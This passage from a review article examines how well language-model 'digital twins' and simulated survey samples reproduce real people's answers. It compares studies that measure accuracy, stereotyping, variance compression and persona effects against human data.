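
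The interviewer followed a script from the American Voices Project, a study of American life, and added its own follow-up questions. Participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, and took a Big Five personality test. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

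On the retest, people gave the same GSS answer as before 79.5 per cent of the time, which is as accurate as a twin could reasonably be. Park and colleagues count only exact matches, so their percentages can't be compared with Peng's accuracy scores, which include partial credit for near misses.

To keep answers out of the prompts, the researchers removed each GSS question from the input when predicting it. They also dropped 27 GSS questions that overlapped with the interview, leaving 150. These are the results:

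| Source of the answers | Exact matches on the GSS |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 35% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Agent with a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Agent with demographics | 60.4% |
| Twin with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned twin with interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
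| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Here too, demographics barely helped, and agents given them did only about one percentage point better than picking the most common answer for everyone. But adding the interview and survey answers closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic agents and the retest.

The twins still scored 67.1 per cent with a random 80 per cent of each interview transcript removed. They scored 68.7 per cent with bullet-point summaries, so what people said mattered much more than how they said it. The interviews directly stated the answers to about one in ten GSS questions and gave the model some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

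### Eight measures of distortion

Park and colleagues also compared the twins with people at the population level. The "gap closed" columns give the share of the demographic agents' distortion that was absent in the twins. For example, the demographic agents had 0.70 of the human spread and the twins had 0.87, so the twins closed 0.17 of the 0.30 gap, or 57 per cent.

| Measure | People | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Gap closed | Gap closed with fine-tuning |
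|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias: distance between average answers, in human standard deviations | 0 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 50% | 64% |
| Variance compression: standard deviation as a share of the human one | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 57% | 67% |
| Distributional distance: how many answer options the answers would have to move, on average, to match the human distribution | 0 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 49% | 62% |
| Over-constraint: average strength of correlation between pairs of questions | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 60% | 71% |
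| Dimensionality collapse: share of variation along a single underlying dimension | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 64% | 77% |
| Ideological sorting: average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 60% | 76% |
| Effect-size inflation: agents' treatment effects divided by human ones, median of five experiments | 1 | 8.2 | 4.9 | 46% | 100% |
| Hyper-rationality: excess movement towards the most profitable choice in five games | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.043 | −4% | −7% |

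The median share of the gap closed was 53.5 per cent for the prompted twins and 69.3 per cent for the fine-tuned ones. The structural distortions were large to begin with. Attitudes followed ideology more than twice as closely among the demographic agents as among people. Even the twins with interviews and surveys retained a good part of this exaggeration of a salient feature.

An agent can score well on one measure and still copy people poorly. The agents with short self-descriptions had weaker correlations between questions than the best prompted twins (0.18 against 0.21), which brought them closer to the human value, but only because their answers were noisier. Their answers also had just 0.56 times the spread of human answers, and they were the least accurate of all the agents.

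Some compression would occur even without a language model. Park and colleagues trained decision trees, a conventional statistical method, to predict each GSS answer from the person's other answers. The trees' predictions had 85% of the human spread, about the same as the best prompted twins. This fits the arithmetic above, since any method that makes a best guess about each person tends to lose variety. But the language model seems to have added some of the over-constraint, because correlations between questions were 1.74 times as strong as the human ones with the twins and 1.45 times with the trees.

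A published survey can also describe a population better than twins do. The public GSS results from 2022 were closer to the distribution of participants' answers than those of any prompted agent. The twins were better at predicting which person gave which answer.

### What the hyper-rationality score measures

The richer data did not reduce hyper-rationality, but the score is harder to interpret than its name suggests. For each game, Park and colleagues calculated which choice would have earned a player the most against the real participants. In most of the games, this was keeping the money or refusing to cooperate. The exception was the first player's choice in the trust game, where money sent to a second player triples and that player decides how much to return. Second players returned 47 per cent on average. Sending is profitable when they return more than a third of the tripled money,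 so the best choice was to send everything.

The score is the average, across five games, of how much further the agents moved towards the profitable choice than people did, with differences in the other direction counted as zero. In one game, the twins with interviews and survey answers contributed 56 per cent of their money to a shared pot, while people contributed 74 per cent. This game accounts for most of the twins' total score of 0.043, because the difference of 0.18, divided by five, contributes 0.036.

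The twins may have stayed near the model's default instead of calculating their profits. With no information about a person, the model contributed exactly half. The twins also sent about half in the trust game, where people sent 68 per cent. This made them less rational than people, but the score doesn't count it. When Park and colleagues counted differences in both directions, the interviews and survey answers reduced the gap by 42 per cent. Nearly all of the reduction came from the prisoner's dilemma, where 98 per cent of demographic agents cooperated, compared with 70 per cent of the twins and 64 per cent of people.

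The fine-tuned twins got almost the same score, 0.044, by behaving differently. They sent 90 per cent in the trust game, and that excess accounts for the whole score. They also contributed 90 per cent to the shared pot, far more than people or a profit-maximiser would. The other group gave too little, so calling both groups "hyper-rational" hides how they differed.

### Fine-tuning on the target questions

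Park and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, for the fine-tuned twins. They trained it on some participants' interviews, survey answers and answers to the questions it would have to predict, then tested it on the other participants. Accuracy on the GSS rose from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent.

This improvement depended on the interviews and survey answers. The same training with only demographics as input gave 62.2 per cent accuracy and closed a median of 28 per cent of the distortion gaps. In the games, that version gave the same answer for every participant.

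The table's 100 per cent for effect sizes also overstates how well the fine-tuned twins reproduced the human effects. It comes from the median of five experiments, and the twins doubled the human effect in one and showed no effect in another. They had also trained on other people's answers to the same experiments, and a new experiment would have no such answers to train on.

Peng and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the panel's earlier answers, without including the new questions in the training. They got their best results from an unmodified GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero. Fine-tuning therefore looks like a good way to fill in missing answers once some people have answered a question, but there is less evidence that it helps with a question nobody has been asked.

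### Peng's tests on Park's twins

Park and colleagues also ran versions of Peng's tests on their own agents. Because they had retest data, they could compare the results with how people score against their own earlier answers. The figures here are in percentage points.

| Test | Demographics only | Interview and survey | People two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with an agent that knows nothing about the person, minus agreement with the person | +14 | −10 | −23 |
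| Agreement with the demographic agent, minus agreement with the person | – | −4 | −19 |
| Accuracy gap by education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Accuracy gap by income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Accuracy gap by political views | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Accuracy gap by religious attendance | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

In the first two rows, a positive number means that an agent resembles the generic or demographic answer more than the person. Unlike Peng's twins, those with both interviews and survey answers were closer to the person than to the stereotype, but only by 4 points, compared with 19 points for people's own second answers. Twins with only an interview or only survey answers were slightly closer to the stereotype.

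The groups whose twins were least accurate, such as people without a high-school degree, also changed their own answers the most when retested two weeks later. Some of the apparent representation bias may therefore come from unstable answers rather than from the model simulating those groups poorly.

Some evidence supported the ideological bias Peng described. Most types of agent expressed more trust in other people than the participants did, although twins given only an interview expressed less. Park and colleagues found hardly any systematic lean towards liberal or conservative answers.

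### Why the two studies disagree

One explanation, which Peng and colleagues raise, is that the studies calculate correlations differently. For personality and games, the main correlations Park and colleagues report are across questions for each person, rather than across people for each question. A generic agent can do well on the first kind. If nearly everybody gives more in one game than in another, an agent that knows this can predict that pattern for most people without knowing anything about them. In the games, the demographic agents had an average correlation of 0.56 across questions but only 0.04 across people.

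This doesn't explain everything, because Park's twins also did well when the researchers compared people with each other. On GSS questions with ordered answers, the correlation across people was 0.64 for the twins given both interviews and survey answers. This type of correlation estimates the relationship between the attitudes behind the answers, and it is usually higher than an ordinary correlation. But the ordinary correlation for personality traits was also high, at 0.56 for the interview twins, compared with Peng's average of 0.20.

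The choice of model doesn't explain the difference either. The interviews and survey answers raised GSS accuracy by about 12 points over demographics with both GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, and their best correlation with any setup was 0.232. But the model does affect some distortions. GPT-4o's demographic agents had 0.94 of the human spread, slightly more than its twins had, so the improvement in compression seen with Opus doesn't hold for language models in general.

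The amount of information also seems unimportant. Peng and colleagues got similar results when they summarised the prompt to a tenth of its length, and Park's twins still performed well with a fifth of the interview.

The two studies differ most in how relevant the twins' information was to the questions. Park's twins predicted GSS answers from other GSS answers and from a conversation about politics, religion, work and family. Peng's twins predicted opinions on topics like digital certificates for luxury goods, mostly from tests of personality, reasoning and economic preferences.

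Conventional statistical models, which measure how much the information can predict without a language model, support the explanation that Park's data contained more clues. Peng and colleagues trained one on up to 650 people's answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. Park's decision trees reached 72.6 per cent on the GSS, compared with 59.3 per cent for always guessing the most common answer.

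The language models in the two studies used the information they had similarly well. Measured by correlation, Peng's twins did as well as a statistical model trained on about 180 people. Park's twins that were given either an interview or survey answers roughly matched a model trained on 200.

Park's economic games provide the most direct evidence. The people, the model and the personal data were the same as for the GSS, but the questions were much less like anything in the prompts. The average correlation across people fell to 0.11, lower than Peng's. People's choices in the games were also less stable, with a retest correlation of 0.44, but the predictions could still have been much better.

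Park's results need more outside checking than Peng's. Park and two co-authors founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth author holds equity in it. The team collected the data and did the first analyses before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. They didn't preregister the distortion measures or the combined and fine-tuned twins. The interviews are private, for good reason, so other researchers can't rebuild the twins. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, have published their data and code.

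Neither team has tested its twins on the other's questions. If interview twins answered the questions in Peng's 19 studies and their answers also had a correlation of about 0.2 with those of the people they copy, the questions would be the main reason for the gap. A much higher correlation would suggest that interviews contain information that 500 survey answers don't.

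## Simulated survey samples compared with real populations

Many simulated surveys give the model a short demographic profile of each person, whereas a digital twin requires hundreds of answers or a long interview from a real person. Researchers take the age, sex, education and other characteristics of people who answered a real survey, put each profile in a prompt, and have the model answer the same questions. They then compare the model's answers with the real ones.

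Agents like these could help pollsters even if they can't predict individuals' answers, as long as they accurately reproduce those of the population and its main groups. Researchers have found that agents can come close to the population's overall answers while greatly exaggerating the differences between groups.

### The first silicon samples

Argyle and colleagues started this line of work in 2023 by giving GPT-3 short backstories based on respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters. Kim and Cho report in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) that GPT-3's simulated opinions and the correlations between them matched the real data reasonably well.

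Bisbee and colleagues (2024) reported much less encouraging results in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*. They also took their personas from the election survey, but used ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 Turbo and had it rate its feelings towards various groups on a "feeling thermometer". The averages looked plausible, but the ratings varied too little, and minor changes to the wording of the prompt changed their distribution. The same prompt also gave significantly different results over a three-month period, so anyone tracking opinion this way could mistake a change in the model for a shift in public opinion.

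### Two surveys and a lookup table

Chen and colleagues ran one test on two large surveys. The GSS supplied ten questions that Americans answered between 2016 and 2024, on subjects such as happiness, abortion, gun permits and confidence in banks. The World Values Survey (WVS) supplied 16 questions on economic values, corruption, immigration, science and religion, with answers from 63 countries. The American profiles included political views and party. The international profiles gave age group, sex, education, type of settlement and country.

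Two Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6) and two Llama models (with 8 billion and 70 billion weights) simulated the respondents. Each model answered both a single-answer prompt, with instructions to pick one option for the person described, and a distribution prompt, with instructions to give a probability for every option, such as 60 per cent in favour and 40 per cent against.

The best part of the design is its simple baseline, a lookup table that Chen and colleagues built from half of the human respondents. The table lists the most common answer for each combination of demographics, or for a broader group if the combination is too rare. They compared its predictions for the other half with the models' predictions. A model that predicts no better than the table adds nothing to what demographics alone reveal about individuals.

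None of the models beat the table. On the US questions, the table and the best model were each right 58.9 per cent of the time, while logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2 per cent. On the WVS questions, the table was right 38.8 per cent of the time, and with the single-answer prompt the models scored 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points lower.

The WVS result looks worse than it is, because most of those questions have a ten-point scale and only an exact match counts. The larger Llama model missed people's answers by 1.83 points on average, only about 5 per cent more than the table's 1.74.

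The table also has the advantage of containing thousands of real answers to the question it predicts, and no such table would exist for a new question. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the agents don't capture individuals beyond their demographics, but it doesn't show that a researcher with no data has a better option than simulating the survey.

### Accurate totals, exaggerated groups

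The models were much better at reproducing a whole population's answers, especially with the distribution prompt. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between human and simulated answers, which ranges from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible). It also shows the median stereotyping index, which is the agents' η² minus the human η². The index is above 0 when group membership explains more of the variation among agents than among people.

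| Survey and model | Divergence, single answer | Divergence, distribution | Index, single answer | Index, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.048 | 0.059 |
| US, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.081 | 0.104 |
| US, Llama 8B | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| US, Llama 70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.031 |
| WVS, Haiku 4.5 | 0.382 | 0.046 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| WVS, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.274 | 0.037 | 0.107 | 0.103 |
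| WVS, Llama 8B | 0.232 | unusable | 0.030 | unusable |
| WVS, Llama 70B | 0.293 | 0.046 | 0.136 | 0.054 |

(With the distribution prompt, 85 per cent of the small Llama model's WVS outputs were invalid, as were 57 per cent of its US outputs and 40 per cent of Haiku's WVS outputs.)

The two prompts probably produce such different results because a single answer forces the model to drop the minority view. Suppose 60 per cent of every group favours the death penalty. A model that always picks the most likely answer will produce a population in which everyone favours it, but a model that can give probabilities may get the 60 per cent right.

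A simulation can match the whole population well while getting groups within it badly wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For example, if 20 per cent of both liberals and conservatives agree with a statement, a simulation in which 0 per cent of liberals and 40 per cent of conservatives agree still gets the total right, provided the groups are equally large. Sonnet showed this problem on the US questions. With the distribution prompt, its answers were very close to the human distribution overall, but it had the highest stereotyping index of any model on those questions.

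The most extreme example is confidence in banks. Political views account for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real Americans' answers, but up to 67 per cent in a model's. Someone who read the simulated survey would conclude that Americans were sharply divided over banks, though the share of real people with "a great deal" of confidence only ranges from 13 to 24 per cent across seven political categories. Real Americans are more politically divided on gender roles, where political views account for about 10 per cent of the variation in their answers, compared with 60 to 69 per cent in the models'.

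These examples are far from typical. Excluding the unusable output, the median index ranged from 0.026 to 0.136, so group membership typically accounted for only 3 to 14 percentage points more of the variation among agents than among people. The US medians cover only three questions (happiness, gender roles and confidence in banks), because η² requires answers that can be put in order.

To include the other questions, Chen and colleagues used Cramér's V, which treats answers as unordered categories. It starts from the number of people who would give each answer in each group if groups and answers were unrelated. The differences between these expected counts and the actual ones are squared, divided by the expected counts and added up to give χ². Then

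V = √(χ² / (n × m)),

where n is the number of respondents and m is one less than the number of groups or the number of answers, whichever is smaller. V runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for the strongest possible one. With the single-answer prompt, Sonnet's median V was 0.152 above the human value on the US questions and 0.160 above it on the WVS.

In both model families, the larger model usually had the higher index. Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that a more capable model isn't a safer simulator. But the small Llama model's low scores may be due to noise. It was the least accurate model on the US questions, and random mistakes spread answers out within groups, which lowers η² without making the agents more like people.

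### Choosing the wrong group

Marketers and campaigners often use surveys to decide which group to target, so Chen and colleagues also measured how the agents would affect that decision. The invented figures below show the share of each of three age groups that would buy a product.

| Age group | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 30% | 20% |
| 35 to 59 | 34% | 55% |
| 60 and over | 38% | 40% |

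The gap between the highest and lowest group is 8 points among people and 35 among agents, so the gap inflation, the ratio of the two, is 4.4. The agents also identify the middle group as the most interested, when it is actually the oldest. The wrong-target rate is how often this kind of mistake occurs across many questions and groupings. Here the mistake would matter little, since the middle group is only 4 points less interested than the oldest.

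This case would also count as a spurious split, in which the human gap is at most 10 points and the agents' gap is at least 25. The spurious-split rate is the share of cases that meet both conditions.

With the single-answer prompt, Sonnet's median gap was 2.3 times the human gap on the US questions and 2.5 times on the WVS. Across all the models, the medians ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 times the human gap. Sonnet picked the wrong group in 50 per cent of the US cases and 72 per cent of the WVS cases. It produced spurious splits in 28 per cent of the WVS cases, and two other models did so in up to 41 per cent. In one such case, people's views on whether the government should provide for everyone differed by less than 5 points between education levels, while the agents' views differed by 74 points.

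The wrong-target rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many groups there were to choose from. A 50 per cent error rate is no better than chance when choosing between men and women, but it is fairly good when choosing among seven political categories, where random picks would be wrong six times out of seven.

### How much of this is sampling noise?

Chen and colleagues calculated the human figures from the full surveys of 14,704 Americans and 91,774 people worldwide. The agents' figures come from samples of only about 100 respondents per question, and several of the measures tend to be too high in small samples.

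If agents' answers had nothing to do with politics, a sample of 100 agents in seven political categories would still show small differences between the categories by chance, and the expected η² would be 6/99, or about 0.06. In the full survey, it would be almost 0. The stereotyping index would therefore be about 0.06 without any stereotyping, which is more than several of the US medians. This bias increases with the number of categories in a grouping, and is about 0.01 for sex. Resampling the same respondents to get a confidence interval, as Chen and colleagues did, doesn't remove the bias.

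Cramér's V is also biased upward in small samples. With seven groups, three possible answers and 100 responses unrelated to group, the standard formula gives about 0.24 on average. The measure doesn't depend on how the answers are numbered, but small-sample bias could still be a reason for the excess.

Noise also affects the choice of a target, so a small survey of real people would have a high wrong-target rate too. If 50 per cent of men and 55 per cent of women like a product, a survey of 50 men and 50 women would show more men than women liking it about three times in ten.

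Small samples can't explain the largest effects, such as an η² of 0.67 where the human value is 0.015. For the 74-point gap between education levels, the 95 per cent interval runs from 60 to 86 points. There is good evidence that the models caricature some groups on some questions, but the typical amount of exaggeration is much less certain. Chen and colleagues could check it with their existing data by drawing 100 real people per question and calculating the same measures for them.

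### Tests by polling organisations

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* on 30 September 2026. Smith and colleagues compared high-quality polls of real people with simulated surveys that used digital twins in place of respondents. They concluded that the AI-generated data did a poor job of duplicating the polls' results. Errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

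Pew's agents made the same kind of mistake as those in the academic benchmark. Smith and colleagues report in the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that the agents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look nearly universal. Near-universal answers compress the variation in opinion, and the poll can miss a minority view that exists among real people.

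High error for Republicans could mean that the agents caricatured them, portrayed them as too moderate, or misjudged their answers to questions unrelated to party. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing the direction of the error as well as its size.

Polling organisations have an interest in showing that people can't be replaced, but they also have unusually good data from real people to compare agents with. Online surveys that anyone can join may contain answers written by AI, so a researcher using them would be comparing agents partly with other agents. Pew Research Center points out that someone could run many fake accounts on such surveys and collect the rewards. Its own panel gives each respondent only one account, and people can't sign themselves up.

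The survey company Verasight ran four experiments that copied popular commercial methods. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating and within 1.8 points on voting intentions for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points.

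Pollsters often ask about presidential approval and publish the results, so a model can get the approval rating right by drawing on old polls. This is little evidence that it can predict answers to questions nobody has asked yet, which are the ones a company would want to simulate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their surveys may also have been in the models' training data, and used recent GSS answers to reduce the problem. They add that memorised results would help the models match the whole population without correcting their errors about individuals and groups.

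Increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error in the Verasight experiments only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a random sample of people, ten times as many respondents would cut sampling error by about two thirds. Most of the agents' error came from the model, so every additional agent repeated it. Newer models, combinations of models and live news didn't help either.

### A Korean panel with invented people

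Kim and Cho tested agents in a different language and on more factual questions. They used about 8,000 profiles of invented Koreans per model, taken from a public collection whose demographics match official statistics. Each profile included a generated life story with hobbies and media tastes. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and the Korean model K-EXAONE answered questions from a national media survey, including whether the person in the profile had used services such as generative AI, video streaming and messaging apps.

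Kim and Cho found an average error of 14 to 19 percentage points in the simulated usage rates for services. The simulated and real rates still had correlations of 0.70 to 0.91, so the simulation might be good enough for ranking the services by popularity, but it would be a poor guide to how many people use any one of them.

The two models also made different mistakes, with Gemini's fitting a stereotype about age and K-EXAONE's looking more like a general tendency to say yes. Kim and Cho measured how uneven the errors were by subtracting the error for the most underestimated group from that for the most overestimated one. Even excluding teenagers, whom the personas represented badly because every persona was at least 19, the difference was 39.5 points for Gemini and 31.2 for K-EXAONE. Errors this uneven can create large false differences between groups or hide real ones, and a researcher who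 switched models could reach different conclusions about which groups use what.

Real data can correct much of this error. Kim and Cho used answers from 30 per cent of the survey's respondents to adjust the simulated answers, then checked the result against the rest. For groups defined by age and sex, the average error fell from 18.3 to 4.9 points for Gemini and from 15.1 to 4.4 for K-EXAONE. But using the 30 per cent's answers alone, without simulation, gave an error of 3.6 points.

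The corrected simulation was more accurate only when the researchers had fewer than roughly 250 to 860 real responses, depending on the model. Even then, it beat a good statistical estimate from the same responses by at most 2.3 points. This is more practical than the comparison with the lookup table because it shows how little real data makes the agents unnecessary.

### Agents can also miss real differences

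Simulations can also understate differences between groups. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* showed that a simulation can lose much of the variation between countries without standard measures detecting it. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that, on questions from Pew surveys, the median model reproduced 76 per cent of group differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22 per cent of those in attitudes. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a comparison with 67,201 people in 74 countries in which models recovered most demographic patterns but only about half of the cultural dimensions.

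One explanation is that a model exaggerates the differences it associates with a group and misses other differences. The word "conservative" is associated with familiar opinions, which a model can exaggerate when a profile mentions politics. It may have far fewer associations with, say, two regions of the same country, and so miss real differences between them. None of these comparisons tests this explanation directly, and their questions, prompts and scoring methods differ too much to settle it.

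*Answering the persona, not the person* also describes work by Boelaert and colleagues (2025), who found strong biases with little variation within a topic, and couldn't predict the direction of the bias from one topic to the next. A single correction is therefore unlikely to fix the problem. Halving every group difference, for example, would improve the results for confidence in banks but worsen them wherever the agents already understate a difference.

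A simulated sample could give correct answers for every group and still distort how opinions fit together. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. They measured how much of the variation in answers lies along a single dimension, such as a left–right scale. If that share is too high, agents' views on different questions are too strongly correlated, as they were in Park's study.

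The distribution prompt can cause the opposite error. It gives probabilities for one question at a time, so a researcher who needs individual agents has to draw each agent's answer to each question. If the draws are independent, two agents with the same profile can differ, but an agent's answers will be related only through that profile. Among real people with identical demographics, answers to different questions are still related. For example, someone who distrusts banks may also distrust large companies.

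### Stated opinions and actual behaviour

Surveys record what people say about themselves, so an agent's correct answer about recycling doesn't show that it would make the same choices as a person with a full bin and no car. Even the Korean questions about media use rely on self-reports. The simulated twins in Park's study predicted survey answers well but were much worse at predicting how the same people would behave in economic games.

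A survey also doesn't test how agents react to new information. It can show that 40 per cent of agents support a policy, the same share as among people, but not that the agents who would change their minds after hearing an argument against it resemble the people who would. Testing that requires an experiment that measures the argument's effect on both agents and people.

Survey respondents don't talk to each other, so matching their answers doesn't show that a simulation can predict who would speak up in a discussion, who would copy whom or how far a rumour would spread. A lookup table of real survey answers would match the population almost perfectly, but it couldn't hold a conversation.

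## Experiments that change what the agent is told about a person

Comparing simulated survey answers with real ones can show that agents exaggerate a group difference, but it seldom shows which part of the prompt is responsible. To find out, researchers change the persona and keep the task the same. If agents answer differently when researchers delete the line "You are a strong Democrat", that line caused the difference. Researchers still need human data to judge whether the difference was too large.

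In these experiments, agents have exaggerated differences between groups when given some cues and flattened them when given others. In one experiment, the differences were about the right size.

### Measuring caricature without human answers

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposed an early method for detecting caricature that needs no human data. The name stands for context, model, persona and topic, which together define a simulation. The paper defines a caricature as a simulation in which the persona's distinguishing features displace the topic.

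Suppose GPT-4 simulates a nonbinary person's forum comments about how to read guitar music. The method compares these comments with two default simulations. In one, an unspecified "person" comments on the same topic, which shows the effect of the topic alone. In the other, a nonbinary person comments on no particular topic, which shows the effect of the persona alone. Cheng and colleagues generated 100 texts for each simulation.

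They then test for individuation, which is whether the persona makes a recognisable difference. They train a classifier to distinguish the nonbinary person's guitar comments from the unspecified person's. If it does no better than chance on new texts, there is no caricature to measure.

If it does better, the program calculates an exaggeration score. It finds the words that distinguish the two default simulations, converts them to vectors, and subtracts the average topic vector from the average persona vector. This gives an axis running from guitar music to nonbinary identity. The score is

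(c − c₀) / (c₁ − c₀),

where c is the average cosine similarity between the guitar comments and the axis, c₀ is the same figure for the unspecified person's comments, and c₁ is the figure for the nonbinary person's comments on no topic. A score of 0 means that the comments stick to the topic as closely as anybody's. A score of 1 means that they are as much about identity as if there were no topic. If c₀ were −0.2, c₁ were 0.4 and c were 0.1, the score would be 0.5.

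The classifier recognised every persona more often than chance. In the forum comments, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. Simulated nonbinary guitarists wrote about self-expression and inclusion, while simulated men praised a guide's clear explanations. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, perhaps because a narrow question leaves less room to talk about identity.

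The method can miss stereotypes. Simulated women had low scores even though, when the prompt gave no topic, some of their comments were about how much easier a new vacuum cleaner made the housework. The method can also penalise accuracy, because it measures exaggeration against the model's own defaults rather than against real people. If members of a group really bring up their identity when they discuss a topic, an accurate agent will get a high exaggeration score.

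### Swapping one fact about an employee

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had human answers for comparison, from a survey that asked 263 Lithuanian employees 68 questions about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. They gave 37 language models the profiles of 100 of these employees, with up to 11 facts in each, and had the models fill in the questionnaire. They then changed a single fact in a profile, for example from manager to non-manager, and ran the models again.

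The table gives the results in human standard deviations, averaged over the questionnaire's 12 scales.

| Fact changed | Shift in agents' answers | Range across models | Difference between human groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or not | 0.49 | 0.18–0.98 | 0.46 |
| University or secondary education | 0.33 | 0.14–0.64 | 0.44 |
| Woman or man | 0.06 | 0.01–0.15 | None detected |

On average the models didn't exaggerate these differences, though some individual models did. Changing the role shifted one measure of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's performance by 1.38 standard deviations, compared with a human difference of 0.64. The human figure for education is weak evidence, because only 15 people in the sample had no more than secondary education. With a group that small, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.2.

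The paired version of Cohen's d would have made the gender effect look much larger, because it divides the average shift by how much the shift varies between agents. A model whose agents all shift by the same small amount therefore gets a high score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.40 for gender on this measure, but its answers moved by only 0.10 human standard deviations.

The swaps also change only one fact about the agent, whereas real managers differ from other employees in education, experience and much else, and the human difference of 0.46 reflects all of these differences. If the manager label alone moves agents by 0.49, full samples of manager and non-manager agents could differ by more than the real groups do. This is an inference from the design, and the swaps did not measure it.

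Agents that got the effect of a cue roughly right were still unrealistic in other ways. In five models, the indirect link between attitudes and performance, through engagement, was four to seven times as strong as it was among people. Adding facts to the profile didn't steadily improve the match either. On an overall similarity score from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.67 when the profile included gender and age, 0.61 when it also included role and education, and 0.70 when it included all 11 facts.

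### Removing parts of a political identity

At the University of Amsterdam, Michailidis and colleagues removed several political cues in turn. They built personas from answers to the 2020 American National Election Studies. Each persona described the person's demographics, hobbies, ideology (such as "slightly liberal") and main political concerns. It also had three openly partisan parts:

- lists of people and groups that the agent "loves" or "hates"
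- a party identity, such as "You are a strong Democrat"
- the person's vote in 2020

The researchers removed the lists first, then the party identity as well, and finally the vote. Every version kept the ideology and political concerns, so the agents always had some political leaning.

Before the agents interacted, they rated both parties on the survey's feeling thermometer, which runs from 0 to 100. When agents had the full persona, the gap between their ratings of their own party and the other party was 15 points wider than among survey respondents. Removing the lists made the gap match the survey's, and removing more information made it smaller than the survey's.

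The way the researchers made the lists may explain part of the excess. They recorded any rating of 90 or above as "love" and any rating of 10 or below as "hate". Someone who rated the Republicans 8 was therefore listed as hating them, and a model that has to turn "hate" back into a number could easily output 0.

The lists had almost no effect on judgements of character. With the full persona, all the Democratic agents described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and the Republican agents described Democrats the same way. These judgements softened only when the party identity was removed. The survey had no comparable questions, so nobody knows how much milder the real respondents' judgements would have been.

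The researchers then placed 500 agents on an imitation of Twitter for 5,000 steps. At each step, an agent saw ten posts and could repost one, share a news headline or do nothing. After reposting, it saw the short public bio of the post's author and chose whether to follow them.

With full personas, virtually no links crossed party lines. Removing the lists and party identity together increased cross-party links the most. For comparison, 21.5 per cent of the links among US state legislators on Twitter cross party lines. Michailidis and colleagues measure segregation with the E–I index, which is the number of cross-party links minus the number of same-party links, divided by the total. Complete segregation scores −1, and a network with the legislators' share of cross-party links scores −0.57.

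Deleting the partisan statements from only the public bios changed little. The statements therefore affected links mainly as instructions to the agent choosing whom to follow, and much less as information about the accounts it could follow.

No version of the persona was realistic on every measure. The one whose party ratings matched the survey still produced almost no cross-party links. When Democratic agents formed about as many cross-party links as the legislators did, the party ratings were too mild. The benchmarks describe politicians and users who follow politicians, rather than the general public. Michailidis and colleagues recommend removing statements to test how much a conclusion depends on the persona, not to search for a persona that fits.

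They also gave half the agents the non-political line "You love soccer" and the other half "You hate soccer", but political polarisation stayed the same. Agents divided more over soccer as they removed the political statements, though never as strongly as the agents had over politics.

The main results come from GPT-4o mini, and three other models gave similar results. *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Michailidis and Santos, 2026), an earlier version of the study, reported a trend towards tighter clusters after the removals, but the longer study found no significant change in clustering.

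### Giving the agent someone else's profile

Removing a label shows that it matters, but an agent with the correct label might still be using other information about the person. *Necessary for What?*, released in November 2026, separated the effect of the label from that of the other information by giving agents the wrong person's profile.

Each agent received eight of a real respondent's survey answers and had to predict that person's answer to another question. Some prompts also included the respondent's own profile, with 15 demographic facts, while others included a randomly chosen respondent's profile or no profile. Eleven open models answered 63 questions about economic inequality from a Pew survey and 27 questions about national identity from another survey.

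The study looked for differences of at least 5 percentage points between two groups of people, and counted how many of them the agents reproduced. These are the Pew results for the median model:

| Profile in the prompt | Groups used to sort the answers | Human differences reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| None | Respondents' real groups | 22.6% |
| The respondent's own | Respondents' real groups | 41.8% |
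| Someone else's | Respondents' real groups | 11.6% |
| Someone else's | Groups given in the prompt | 36% |

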